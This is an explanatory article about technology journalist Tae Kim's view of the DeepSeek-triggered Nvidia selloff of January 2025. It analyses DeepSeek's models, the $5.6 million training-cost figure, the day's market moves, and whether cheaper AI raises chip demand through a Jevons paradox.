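# Tae Kim on DeepSeek and Nvidia's January 2025 selloff

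## Why did Nvidia's shares fall on 27 January 2025?

Tae Kim is a technology journalist who wrote *The Nvidia Way*, a history of the American chip designer Nvidia. In January 2025 he was a senior writer at the financial magazine Barron's. He had earlier been a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion and an analyst at a technology hedge fund, and he has worked independently since 2026, as he recounts in *Tae’s New Substack Launches TODAY*. When Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) in a single day, Kim thought the market had misread the news. His opinion carried some weight because he had written the book and interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

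The news concerned DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, which had released two language models that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Developers train such a model by running a long computation on data. Each answer the finished model gives then takes more computation, called inference. Specialised chips supply most of this computing work, or compute, and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) had more than 80% of the market for AI computing in data centres, according to *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025). If good models needed far less compute, Nvidia might sell far fewer GPUs.

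### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek released the first model, V3, in late December 2024. V3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it trailed both on factual questions in English.

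V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for any given token (a word or piece of a word), because it has a "mixture of experts" design. Most layers of the network contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token and leaves the other 248 unused, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. To score each expert, the router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token with a list that represents the expert, then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight highest scores, rescales them to sum to one, and uses them as weights in adding up the eight experts' outputs. A shared expert also processes every token.

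As a rule of thumb, a model performs one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter in use. V3 therefore performs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.34 trillion for a model of the same size that uses every parameter. This reduces the computation needed for both training and inference, but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machines must therefore keep all 671 billion parameters in memory.

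Google had already used mixtures of experts in machine translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral had used them in a well-known open model, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out. DeepSeek refined the method and combined it with other efficiency measures. It stored many numbers in 8 bits rather than 16 or 32, compressed the model's working memory of earlier text, and scheduled the traffic between GPUs so that chips spent less time idle.

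The second model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training shifted the model towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released R1, which also learned from worked examples and general data, scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%.

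Two further details about R1 have opposite implications for chip demand. DeepSeek advertised it as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1. But the model's answers grew longer during training, reaching hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, and each token uses inference compute. Nvidia emphasized the demand from inference. In a statement that Axios' *Nvidia shares plunge as DeepSeek promises new AI path* carried on the day of the fall, the company praised DeepSeek's work and said that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs".

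### The $5.6 million figure

The number that frightened investors most came from a small table near the start of the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its GPUs had spent on the training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5,576,000

Nearly all the GPU hours, 2,664,000, went into the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek completed this stage in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed as a reduced version of its H100 to comply with American export rules. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and the finishing stage took 5,000.

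DeepSeek used little compute by the standards of the time. In *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, cited industry estimates that the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models took around 30 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times as many as DeepSeek's model. He doubted that Llama was better.

DeepSeek openly said that the sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes wages and the cost of training a model in the R1 series, which supplied material for part of V3's final training stage. These omissions matter much more than the assumed rental price, since even at $4 an hour the run would have cost only about $11 million. Nobody outside the company could work out from the table how much it had cost to reach the point where one successful run was possible.

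Many reports then attributed the figure to R1. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, for instance, compared "under $6 million" with the reported cost of developing o1. In a later revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put R1's additional training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Adding that to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million, so the mix-up barely changes the dollar amount. The worse mistake was comparing the cost of a final training run with a rival's whole development budget.

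Some people doubted the hardware claims altogether. Kahn reported that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 H100s. Wang offered no public proof. Even if he was right, nobody can work out how many hours one training run took from how many GPUs a company has, so his claim bears more on DeepSeek's total spending than on the $5.6 million.

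### The day's trading

Nvidia's shares fell $24.20, or just under 17%, to close at $118.42 on Monday 27 January, according to the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). The company lost $593 billion of market value, more than any company on Wall Street had lost in a day before. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was $279 billion.

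Other outlets give slightly different numbers. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* gives a closing price of $118.58, and a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore gives a loss of $589 billion. The two discrepancies may have the same cause, since a difference of 16 cents across Nvidia's roughly 24.5 billion shares comes to about $4 billion. Reuters' price, price change and percentage are consistent with one another, so they are the ones to use.

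The losses spread well beyond Nvidia. Bloomberg's *TSMC shares in focus on return from holiday after DeepSeek jolt* reports how much the American-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as AI stocks tumble* (2025) lists the closing levels of the main indexes.

| Share or index | Change on 27 January | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | Carew and colleagues |
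| Broadcom (chips) | −17.4% | Carew and colleagues |
| TSMC, American-listed shares | −13% | Bloomberg |
| Vertiv (data-centre equipment) | −29.9% | Carew and colleagues |
| Vistra (electricity) | −28.3% | Carew and colleagues |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | Carew and colleagues |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.07% | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 | −1.46% | Xinhua |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.65% | Xinhua |

Higher figures for Broadcom (19%) and TSMC (15%) also circulate; McKenna took them in mid-afternoon, before the close.

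Companies that sell chips, cooling equipment and electricity to data centres fell hardest, while Microsoft, which buys the chips, lost little and the Dow rose. Investors were marking down businesses that depend on the construction of AI data centres, rather than selling technology shares or shares in general.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's share price depended on years of profit growth, so doubts about that growth could lower the price. The shares had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and according to Reuters they traded at 56 times earnings. At that multiple, a year's profit equals less than 2% of the share price, so buyers were relying on profits to grow and last. Analysts had few doubts that they would, and on 31 January, after the fall, MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 still rated the stock a buy and none rated it a sell.

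If DeepSeek had shown that a given result needs a tenth of the compute, as the comparison with Llama roughly suggests, customers would have to want ten times as much AI work to keep buying the same number of GPUs. Nvidia's valuation was based on the expectation that they would buy many more. Cheaper AI might well stimulate that much extra use, which economists call the Jevons paradox, but on 27 January this was still a forecast, whereas DeepSeek had already presented its efficiency gain.

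The best-known version of the bearish argument came from Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst who had moved into software. He wrote "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", nearly 12,000 words long, in one sitting and published it on his personal blog early on Saturday 25 January. Emanuel told MarketWatch that he had not shorted the stock, or bet on its fall. Prominent venture capitalists shared the post with millions of followers over the weekend. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, called it a candidate for "the most impactful short research report ever".

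Most of Emanuel's essay is about Nvidia's profit margins, which he thought competition would wear down. Only the last part is about DeepSeek. In *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, Willison (2025) lists the four advantages that Emanuel credited to the company: reliable driver software, the CUDA programming system that most AI engineers know, fast links between GPUs, and profits large enough to pay for more research than anyone else could afford. Emanuel saw a threat to each. Newer programming tools let engineers write code once and run it on several makers' chips. The start-up Cerebras was building chips so large that the links between them mattered less. Above all, Nvidia's biggest customers, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, were designing their own AI chips, and Nvidia's high prices gave them a strong reason to do so.

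Emanuel's essay is harder to dismiss than the day's headlines. He anticipated the obvious objection, that a one-off efficiency gain soon stops mattering in a market growing exponentially, and granted that it had some truth. But he argued that the share price would fall if sales growth slowed even modestly or the profit margin dropped by a few points. Demand for compute could rise steeply and Nvidia's shareholders could still lose money, if the extra work went to other companies' chips or Nvidia had to cut its prices to keep it.

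His argument was weakest on DeepSeek. He accepted an estimate that V3 was around 45 times more efficient to train than its rivals, far above the factor of ten in the Llama comparison, and suggested that total demand for compute might, naively, shrink by a factor of 25 or 30. Demand would shrink that much only if people kept asking AI for the same amount of work after its price collapsed. Other alarming claims circulating that day were wrong. Kahn wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, but the full model has 671 billion parameters. A laptop can instead run one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output and released with it.

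### Was DeepSeek the cause?

Lee did not believe that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so he saw no obvious reason why its success should be bad for Nvidia, and he found it even harder to explain why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1. He suspected that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. The announcement did not cause a second selloff, which is what one would expect if traders already knew about the plan. Lee admitted that he could not prove any of this.

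The timing is even more puzzling than he suggested. The $5.6 million figure had been public since 26 December, a month before the selloff, and Nvidia's shares rose in the week of R1's release. Other news that week may partly explain the rise. AI shares rallied on Wednesday 22 January after Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to top Apple's download chart, Emanuel's essay circulated, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". By Monday, many more Nvidia investors had heard the information, though very little of it was new.

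The tariff theory also fits the table of losses badly. A tax on Taiwanese chips doesn't explain well why Vistra, an American electricity company, lost more than a quarter of its value, or why it fell twice as far as TSMC. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, also relies on TSMC, but by Lee's own figures it fell only 6%. A sudden fear that fewer data centres would be built explains the losses at Vistra and Vertiv much better. Lee's point that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips drew a reply from one of his readers, who said it had used a limited number of older ones, which made the newest and most expensive chips look overpriced.

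Emanuel guessed that Nvidia employees had read his essay and sold shares they had held for years, because his website had drawn an unusual number of readers in San Jose, near the company's headquarters. MarketWatch found this plausible but hard to prove. Such sales cannot have started the rout, which began in Asia and spread to Europe before the New York market opened.

Tariffs may still have added to TSMC's losses. The Taipei market was closed for the Lunar New Year. The Edge Malaysia reported that TSMC's shares there fell by as much as 6.6% when it reopened a week later, as investors worried about both DeepSeek and American trade policy. By then, nobody could separate the effects of the two. For Nvidia's fall on 27 January, DeepSeek remains a much more likely explanation than tariffs, with the weekend's publicity as the trigger.

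## What did Tae Kim say about DeepSeek and the selloff?

Kim gave his bluntest verdict on the selloff about a year later, when he left Barron's and started a newsletter called Key Context. In the launch post, he counted himself among a handful of writers who had disputed what he called the "false narrative" that DeepSeek's efficiency would leave the industry with too much computing capacity. "I was proven right on DeepSeek," he wrote, adding that the fears were exaggerated and that stocks had recovered. He blamed journalists who understood little of the technology but "piled on anyway".

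He wrote the post to sell subscriptions, and he doesn't name or quote anything in it that he published in January 2025. Readers therefore can't tell how confident he was, or what reasons he gave, before the outcome was known. He does include a message from an unnamed reader who was glad to have him "back firmly in seat for the DeepSeek moment", so he presumably commented at the time, but the message doesn't indicate what he said.

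This makes it risky to say which arguments Kim made in the week of the crash. Adam Clark and George Glover, not Kim, wrote the Barron's article "Why the DeepSeek Chip Selloff Could Be Overblown". Kim also shouldn't be credited with applying the Jevons paradox to DeepSeek. He doesn't mention it in the launch post, and when an interviewer raised cheaper models in July 2026, he argued instead that people find more uses for more capable models.

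His claim to have been one of very few is also exaggerated. Timothy Lee doubted that DeepSeek was bad news for Nvidia, Clark and Glover made their case in Kim's own magazine, and nearly all the analysts who covered Nvidia kept recommending the shares. Kim may have been in a minority among journalists, but he was close to the consensus among people who followed Nvidia for a living.

### The Barron's article of 21 February 2025

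Kim's first firmly dated piece on the subject appeared in Barron's three and a half weeks after the crash, under the headline "Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says the DeepSeek Reaction Was Wrong. Here's Why." Huang had made that judgement in an interview with Alex Bouzari, chief executive of DataDirect Networks (DDN), which sells data storage for AI systems. Other outlets covered the same remarks. Nolan's (2025) *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* appeared in Fortune on the same day as Kim's piece.

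Huang thought investors had treated R1 as a sign that "AI is finished". Quartz reported that he expected R1 to increase demand for compute, because reasoning is "fairly compute intensive". DeepSeek's own model performs about 74 billion operations per token, so answering a question directly in 200 tokens would take about 15 trillion operations. If the model first worked through 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer would take about 163 trillion, or 11 times as many. On those assumptions, switching from direct answers to reasoning would cancel out a tenfold gain in efficiency even if people asked no more questions than before.

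Huang's argument therefore depends on people choosing models that do more work per answer, rather than on low prices attracting new customers, as the Jevons paradox does. He was also an interested party, since he runs the company that sells the chips, and his interviewer's company sells storage to the same data centres.

Kim himself added that earnings reports from big technology companies, which are Nvidia's customers, had eased investors' worries. He said those companies' planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) for 2025 had reached $335 billion, 16% above earlier expectations. That implies an increase of about $46 billion from an earlier figure of about $289 billion.

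Kim's addition is better evidence than Huang's opinion because it concerns how the buyers planned to spend their own money. If DeepSeek had convinced them that they needed far fewer chips, their plans would probably have reflected that. But large companies plan data centres well ahead, so they may have settled some of the increase before R1 came out. Capital expenditure also covers buildings, power equipment and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Jeffrey Emanuel's main worry in January was that customers would turn to such chips, which could happen even as total spending rose.

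### DeepSeek as a false alarm

On 2 December 2025, Kim appeared on TBPN, a live technology talk show, to discuss whether Google's AI chips, called TPUs, threatened Nvidia. According to TBPN Digest's *Tae Kim on Nvidia's culture, the TPU threat, and why Blackwell demand* (2025), a third-party summary, not a transcript, he thought the scare resembled earlier ones over DeepSeek, export restrictions on China and customers' custom chips, which had all passed while Nvidia's shares rose tenfold.

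This argument is weaker than it looks, because a share price can rise tenfold even if one of the warnings was correct, as long as other things go well enough. For example, Kim himself thought that access to the Chinese market could bring Nvidia roughly $50 billion a year, so the restrictions were costing it a great deal. His specific points about TPUs are more persuasive. Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to buy chips from a direct rival in cloud computing, and most companies lacked the engineers to move their software off Nvidia's system.

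He also said that reasoning had accelerated demand for compute more than anything else over the previous year, which is close to what Huang had predicted in February. He pointed out that Nvidia's sales of networking equipment had risen 162% in a year. Data centres usually buy this equipment about six months before they install the GPUs, so he expected GPU sales to be "bonkers" over the next two or three quarters. As evidence that customers were benefiting from their spending, he cited companies' own reports, such as an 80% cut in the cost of processing paperwork at Rocket Mortgage, an American home lender.

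Kim returned to the show on 30 March 2026, with Nvidia's shares 21% below their high for the year. In TBPN's *Why I Think Nvidia Is Perfectly Positioned In The AI Race* (2026), he compared the mood to "Groundhog Day". A year earlier, investors had worried about DeepSeek and then about President Trump's tariffs. This time they had worried about AI spending and then about the war with Iran. He thought Nvidia's business was healthy both times.

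By then his case rested on inference, especially for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He had spoken to dozens of engineers at Meta, Google and Nvidia, and all described a shortage of compute. People were writing bots to grab any Nvidia B200, a recent GPU, that came up for rent. Agents also search the web and query databases, which ordinary processors (CPUs) handle, so he expected a shortage of CPUs too.

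In the same interview, Kim said that Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models, was what people had imagined DeepSeek to be, because it runs well on local machines. DeepSeek's full R1 model was far too large for that. He added that Nvidia doesn't mind whether a model is open or closed, as long as people use more AI. This is true of large models that run in data centres full of Nvidia's GPUs, but less obviously true of small ones that run on phones or laptops with another company's chips.

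Kim came closest to the Jevons paradox with an example from his own research. In March 2026, two chatbots could correctly collect the same-store sales of six restaurant chains in a minute or two. A year earlier, chatbots got the figures wrong, and the task took him one or two hours. TBPN Digest's *Tae Kim* (2026) concludes that deeper research on each question becomes worthwhile, which uses more tokens. However, this example is about saving the analyst's time, so it shows how better AI creates work for chips even if the price per token never changes.

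The same summary contains Kim's only real qualification on this subject. He accepted that a compute glut was possible in theory if AI spending turned out to be a bubble, but he didn't believe it was one. He pointed to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, which reported that its H100s were lasting five or six years and still renting for about 95% of their original price. Rent on older chips is a sensible thing to check because it should be among the first prices to fall in a glut.

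### Kimi and the second DeepSeek scare

Chip shares fell in July 2026. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a new version of its open-weight model, Kimi, and there was also bad news from Iran and several alarming reports about AI spending. On 29 July one of TBPN's hosts suggested to Kim that the market was repeating its reaction to DeepSeek, on the reasoning that open models would reduce costs and investors should therefore pull back.

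Kim agreed about the resemblance but drew the opposite conclusion. In TBPN's *RSI Is Closer Than People Think, Per Tae Kim* (2026), he recalled that the market had expected DeepSeek's efficiency to cause a glut, but that DeepSeek, as a reasoning model, "created a ton of demand". He expected the same of Kimi, because "when you have more capable models that come out, people find uses for them". This is the fullest explanation he has given of why he thinks the fear of January 2025 was mistaken, and it is based on the models' capabilities rather than their cost.

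He also denied that Kimi was efficient. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and its developers recommended running it on a server with 64 GPUs. Demand overwhelmed their servers on the first day. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing a model needs, though, since a model such as V3 uses only a small share of them for each token. The crowded servers are better evidence for Kim's view, although a first-day rush reflects curiosity as well as lasting demand.

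His boldest prediction in the interview was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said that if this happened "in the next three, six, nine months", it would use an enormous amount of compute. He took blog posts from Anthropic as a sign that it was close. He also cited likes from researchers at the leading laboratories on his X posts about it, which are very weak evidence.

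By this time sceptics had a new reason to doubt the demand figures, because Nvidia was helping to finance its own customers. If a chip maker lends or invests the money that pays for its chips, its sales are a weaker measure of what customers would buy unaided. Kim had already addressed part of this in December, when he rejected the idea that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI amounted to a discount, since Nvidia would receive a share of the company in return. That is a fair answer about the price of the chips, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have afforded them without the investment.

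In July he responded to two more news reports. The Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was the tenant of a $50 billion data centre in Texas. Kim pointed out that the total covered 30 years and assumed a renewal after 15, which made it a "rounding error" for a company selling about $320 billion a year. The second report was much harder to dismiss. The Wall Street Journal said that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee worth up to $250 billion for SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, in connection with OpenAI. Kim declined to speculate and told people to wait for the details.

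### Kim's sources and interests

Kim knows Nvidia unusually well. For his book he interviewed more than 100 people, including Huang, the other two co-founders and current executives, according to The Investor's Podcast's *THE NVIDIA WAY* (2025). A reporter who wants to keep such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The book was also new when the shares crashed, so Kim had a history of Nvidia's success to promote just as investors began to doubt that the success would last. None of this shows that Nvidia influenced what he wrote.

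His income has depended more directly on investors since he left Barron's. Subscribers to Key Context pay for five to ten "bull/bear calls" a year, along with analysis and interviews. Kim states in *About Tae* that he owns no individual American technology shares and no stakes in private technology companies, though he may hold diversified funds, and that he pays for his own travel to events such as Nvidia's conference. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, at least for the period the policy covers, but he still has a commercial one. He advertises the newsletter with messages from readers who made money on Nvidia, and people who own a share tend to like reading that its critics are wrong.

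On the other hand, Kim's newsletter loses its value if his calls are bad, and he has not always been bullish. He says he warned about Nvidia's rising inventories in 2022, before its shares halved, and urged Intel to cut its dividend before its shares fell similarly. His paying subscribers include Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis.

Kim's interviews may make him sound more uniformly optimistic than he is, because he is often invited on air when shares have fallen and someone wants to hear why they shouldn't have. In July 2026, TBPN's hosts joked about keeping him as a "strategic reserve" to call on whenever the market was down.

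A more serious weakness is that much of his evidence comes from people who sell chips. In the July interview he relied on Huang's statement that the industry had enough supply to double its revenue every year, and on executives at the memory maker SK Hynix who said customers wanted five to six times what they could deliver. He also relied on AMD's chief executive, who in three months had raised her forecast of the 2030 CPU market for AI agents from $120 billion to $220 billion. Sellers see orders before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect a shortage, and customers who fear one may ask for more than they need. Kim was cautious when AMD suggested that Nvidia's software advantage was fading, remarking that "AMD is incentivized to say" so, but he had accepted AMD's forecast a few minutes earlier without the same caution.

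## Does cheaper AI increase the demand for chips?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, about the danger that Britain would run out of coal. He thought more efficient steam engines would bring the shortage closer, though some people expected them to delay it. An engine that burned less coal was cheaper to run, so mines, factories, railways and shipping companies would use many more engines. He made the same argument about iron-smelting furnaces. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) quotes his prediction that their growing number would "more than make up for the diminished consumption of each". Economists now call it a Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption.

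On the day Nvidia's shares crashed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Fortune, 2025). He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Digitopoly's April 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* compares GPUs to coal and running AI models to turning wheels.

Nadella's post was about the use of AI, though, not chip purchases. People use more of almost anything when it gets cheaper, but chip demand rises only if use grows faster than efficiency, which is a much stronger claim. Microsoft buys chips and sells AI services, so it didn't need chip demand to rise, but it did need investors to believe that the tens of billions of dollars it had spent on AI infrastructure would pay off.

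### When efficiency raises demand

Suppose AI developers become A times as efficient, so that an answer of a given quality takes 1/A as much compute as before. If compute is the only cost and competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price of an answer also falls to 1/A of what it was.

How many more answers people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If e is the same at every price, cutting the price to 1/A multiplies the number of answers by A^e. Each answer needs 1/A as much compute, so total compute changes by

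A^e × 1/A = A^(e−1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | AI output | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of the former level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | no change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

AI use more than triples even in the top row, but demand for compute there falls by two thirds. Nadella would have been right about AI use growing in all three cases, but chip demand rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

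The formula also provides a check on the alarming forecasts. Jeffrey Emanuel's naive estimate was that a 45-fold gain in efficiency might shrink compute demand by a factor of 25 or 30. That implies an elasticity between 0.11 and 0.15, which means halving the price of AI would raise its use by only about a tenth.

Sellers may not pass on the whole saving to customers. If efficiency improves tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, then with a demand elasticity of 1.5, output rises about 11-fold and compute use rises only 12%.

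### How much do buyers respond to price?

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there at different prices, so the economists could compare their sales without differences between models distorting the result. When a seller's price was 1% lower, its sales were about 1.1% higher.

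By the formula, an elasticity of 1.1 means that a tenfold efficiency gain raises compute use by about a quarter. But some of a seller's new customers switch from its rivals, which adds nothing to total demand. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower than 1.1, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results counted against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They left the longer run open because companies take time to decide how to use AI and may respond to a year of falling prices but not to a week of them.

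*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, found a far weaker link between price and use. Across different models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison is a poor guide to what happens when a given model gets cheaper, because expensive models are often better and people choose them for that reason. In Demirer's data, too, the estimated elasticity was only about half as large before the economists controlled for differences between models.

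Market-wide figures look much more favourable to Nadella. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the consultancy Bain's finding that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while customers' token use grew by 450%. Customers used 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. If the price cut had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the combination of cheaper tokens and higher spending "Jevons paradox in action".

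Lower prices may not explain the increase in use, because models also improved during that year. Bain's own explanation was that companies upgraded to newer models, which took on more complex tasks and used more tokens for each. Kim's view that people find uses for more capable models fits Bain's figures at least as well as the Jevons paradox does.

### More compute per answer

Jensen Huang had already argued that reasoning models would raise demand because they do more work per answer. On 26 February 2025, after Nvidia reported its results, he told CNBC that reasoning took "100 times more" computation than earlier methods, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia CEO Huang says AI has to do ‘100 times more' computation*.

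Huang had put it more cautiously to analysts, telling them that such models "can consume 100 times more compute", according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia CEO claims reasoning models will boost GPU demand*. A longer extract from the call in Fierce Sensors shows that he was comparing them with the one-shot answers of early language models. By March he had dropped the "can", and NBC Miami's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang on why DeepSeek's new model will need ‘100 times’* quotes him as saying that reasoning AI "consumes 100 times more compute than a non-reasoning AI".

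A hundredfold increase is possible but high for an ordinary question. A model that could answer directly in 200 tokens would have to produce about 20,000, more than R1 typically produced. But Huang doesn't need the figure to be typical. If one question in ten uses 100 times as much compute and the other nine use the same as before, average compute per question rises to 10.9 times its previous level, enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

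It is less clear how much of this extra demand came from cheaper AI. OpenAI's o1 was already on sale when DeepSeek released R1, so reasoning models would have spread anyway. But R1's price was a small fraction of o1's, which makes long reasoning worth buying for many more questions. Cheaper AI and longer answers therefore reinforce each other, though Huang's argument would hold to some extent even if prices had not fallen.

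### Stronger models for the same money

Developers can also spend their savings on better models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gave a simplified example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week of the crash. Suppose a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of important coding tasks and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. If researchers then double training efficiency, the 60% model costs $50 million. Amodei said that companies still spend the $100 million or more, rather than keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. On his scale, $100 million would now buy a model that solves about 66% of the tasks.

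Amodei also thought DeepSeek's savings were not unusual. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He said American companies had developed the rival models about a year before V3 and that V3 was somewhat worse, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train. Developers had planned their spending with such improvements in mind, and he found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

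Amodei knew firsthand how a leading developer sets its budget. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his case would have been weaker if DeepSeek had shown that chips mattered less. His account holds only while developers have the money to keep spending, as he acknowledged. Each further step in his example costs ten times as much as the last, so investors have to keep believing that the next model will earn back its cost.

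Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a similar conclusion within weeks of the crash, but it thought the comparison with coal was misleading. In its essay, Epoch considered whether cheaper AI draws spending away from other things, especially wages. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a fall in the price of AI leads buyers to shift enough spending to AI to increase its share of the economy.

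Epoch gave two reasons to expect cheaper AI to increase the demand for chips. The first is the effect on training that Amodei described, which depends on whether a new method still works in very large models. Epoch thought DeepSeek's main improvements to V3 would. Training a small model on a larger model's answers, by contrast, mostly gives more people access to abilities that already exist. The second reason is that cheaper AI can replace more paid work. American wages came to about 60% of GDP, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware, so AI that could do everyone's job might raise spending on compute a hundredfold.

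As evidence, Epoch pointed out that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms improved quickly. This refutes the idea that greater efficiency must reduce spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, because new products and eager investors could have raised spending anyway.

The longer history of computing is less reassuring for chip makers. Computers' share of GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as computing became vastly cheaper. After the dot-com crash the share fell, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch suggested that buyers had by then met most of their needs, and acknowledged that the same could happen with AI if it never progressed much beyond chatbots. Its forecast depends on AI becoming able to do a large part of people's work.

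### The economists' doubts

Other economists were less sure that demand would rise enough. *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), a commentary from the Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, called the idea "at best, questionable". The Economist published an article headlined "Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong".

Studies of energy give them some support. Someone who buys a more efficient car may drive further, but usually not so much further that it burns more fuel than the old one. Planet Money reports that most economists who study modern energy markets find effects of this modest size. Outside energy, researchers have found that more efficient irrigation can lead farmers to use more water overall. Digitopoly reasonably concludes that demand for GPUs could go either way. That supports Nadella against anyone who was certain that chip sales would fall, but it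 gives no reason to be certain that they would rise.

People may also run out of things they want AI to do. The usual comparison is with farming. Machines made food much cheaper, but people could eat only so much more of it, and the share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40% around 1900 to under 2% now. One reply is that AI agents can work without anyone reading everything they write, so human attention limits demand for AI much less than appetite limits demand for food.

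Budgets still limit companies' use of AI. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, Rogelberg reports, and later capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A company that has reached such a cap buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. If the price halved because each token needs half as much compute, the company's total use of compute stays the same. It will use more compute only if it raises the cap, and it will probably want to see some return on the money first.

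Coal may also be an unusually favourable comparison. Jevons wrote while Britain was industrialising quickly and engineers kept finding new uses for steam engines. Few markets are like that, though AI in 2025 was arguably closer to it than today's car and refrigerator markets, since developers were still finding new uses for it. It matters more to Nvidia's shareholders that a GPU works for years, unlike coal, which is used up when burned.

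### More compute, less profit

GPUs last for years, so Nvidia's sales depend largely on how fast the use of compute grows. For example, if the world's data centres have 100 units of computing capacity and 20 wear out each year, their owners will buy 70 units when demand grows by 50%, with 50 to expand and 20 to replace old chips. If demand grows by only 20%, they will buy 40. Nvidia's sales would then be 43% lower than with 50% growth, even though the world would be using more compute than ever. An investor could accept that cheaper AI raises the demand for compute and still have a good reason to sell Nvidia.

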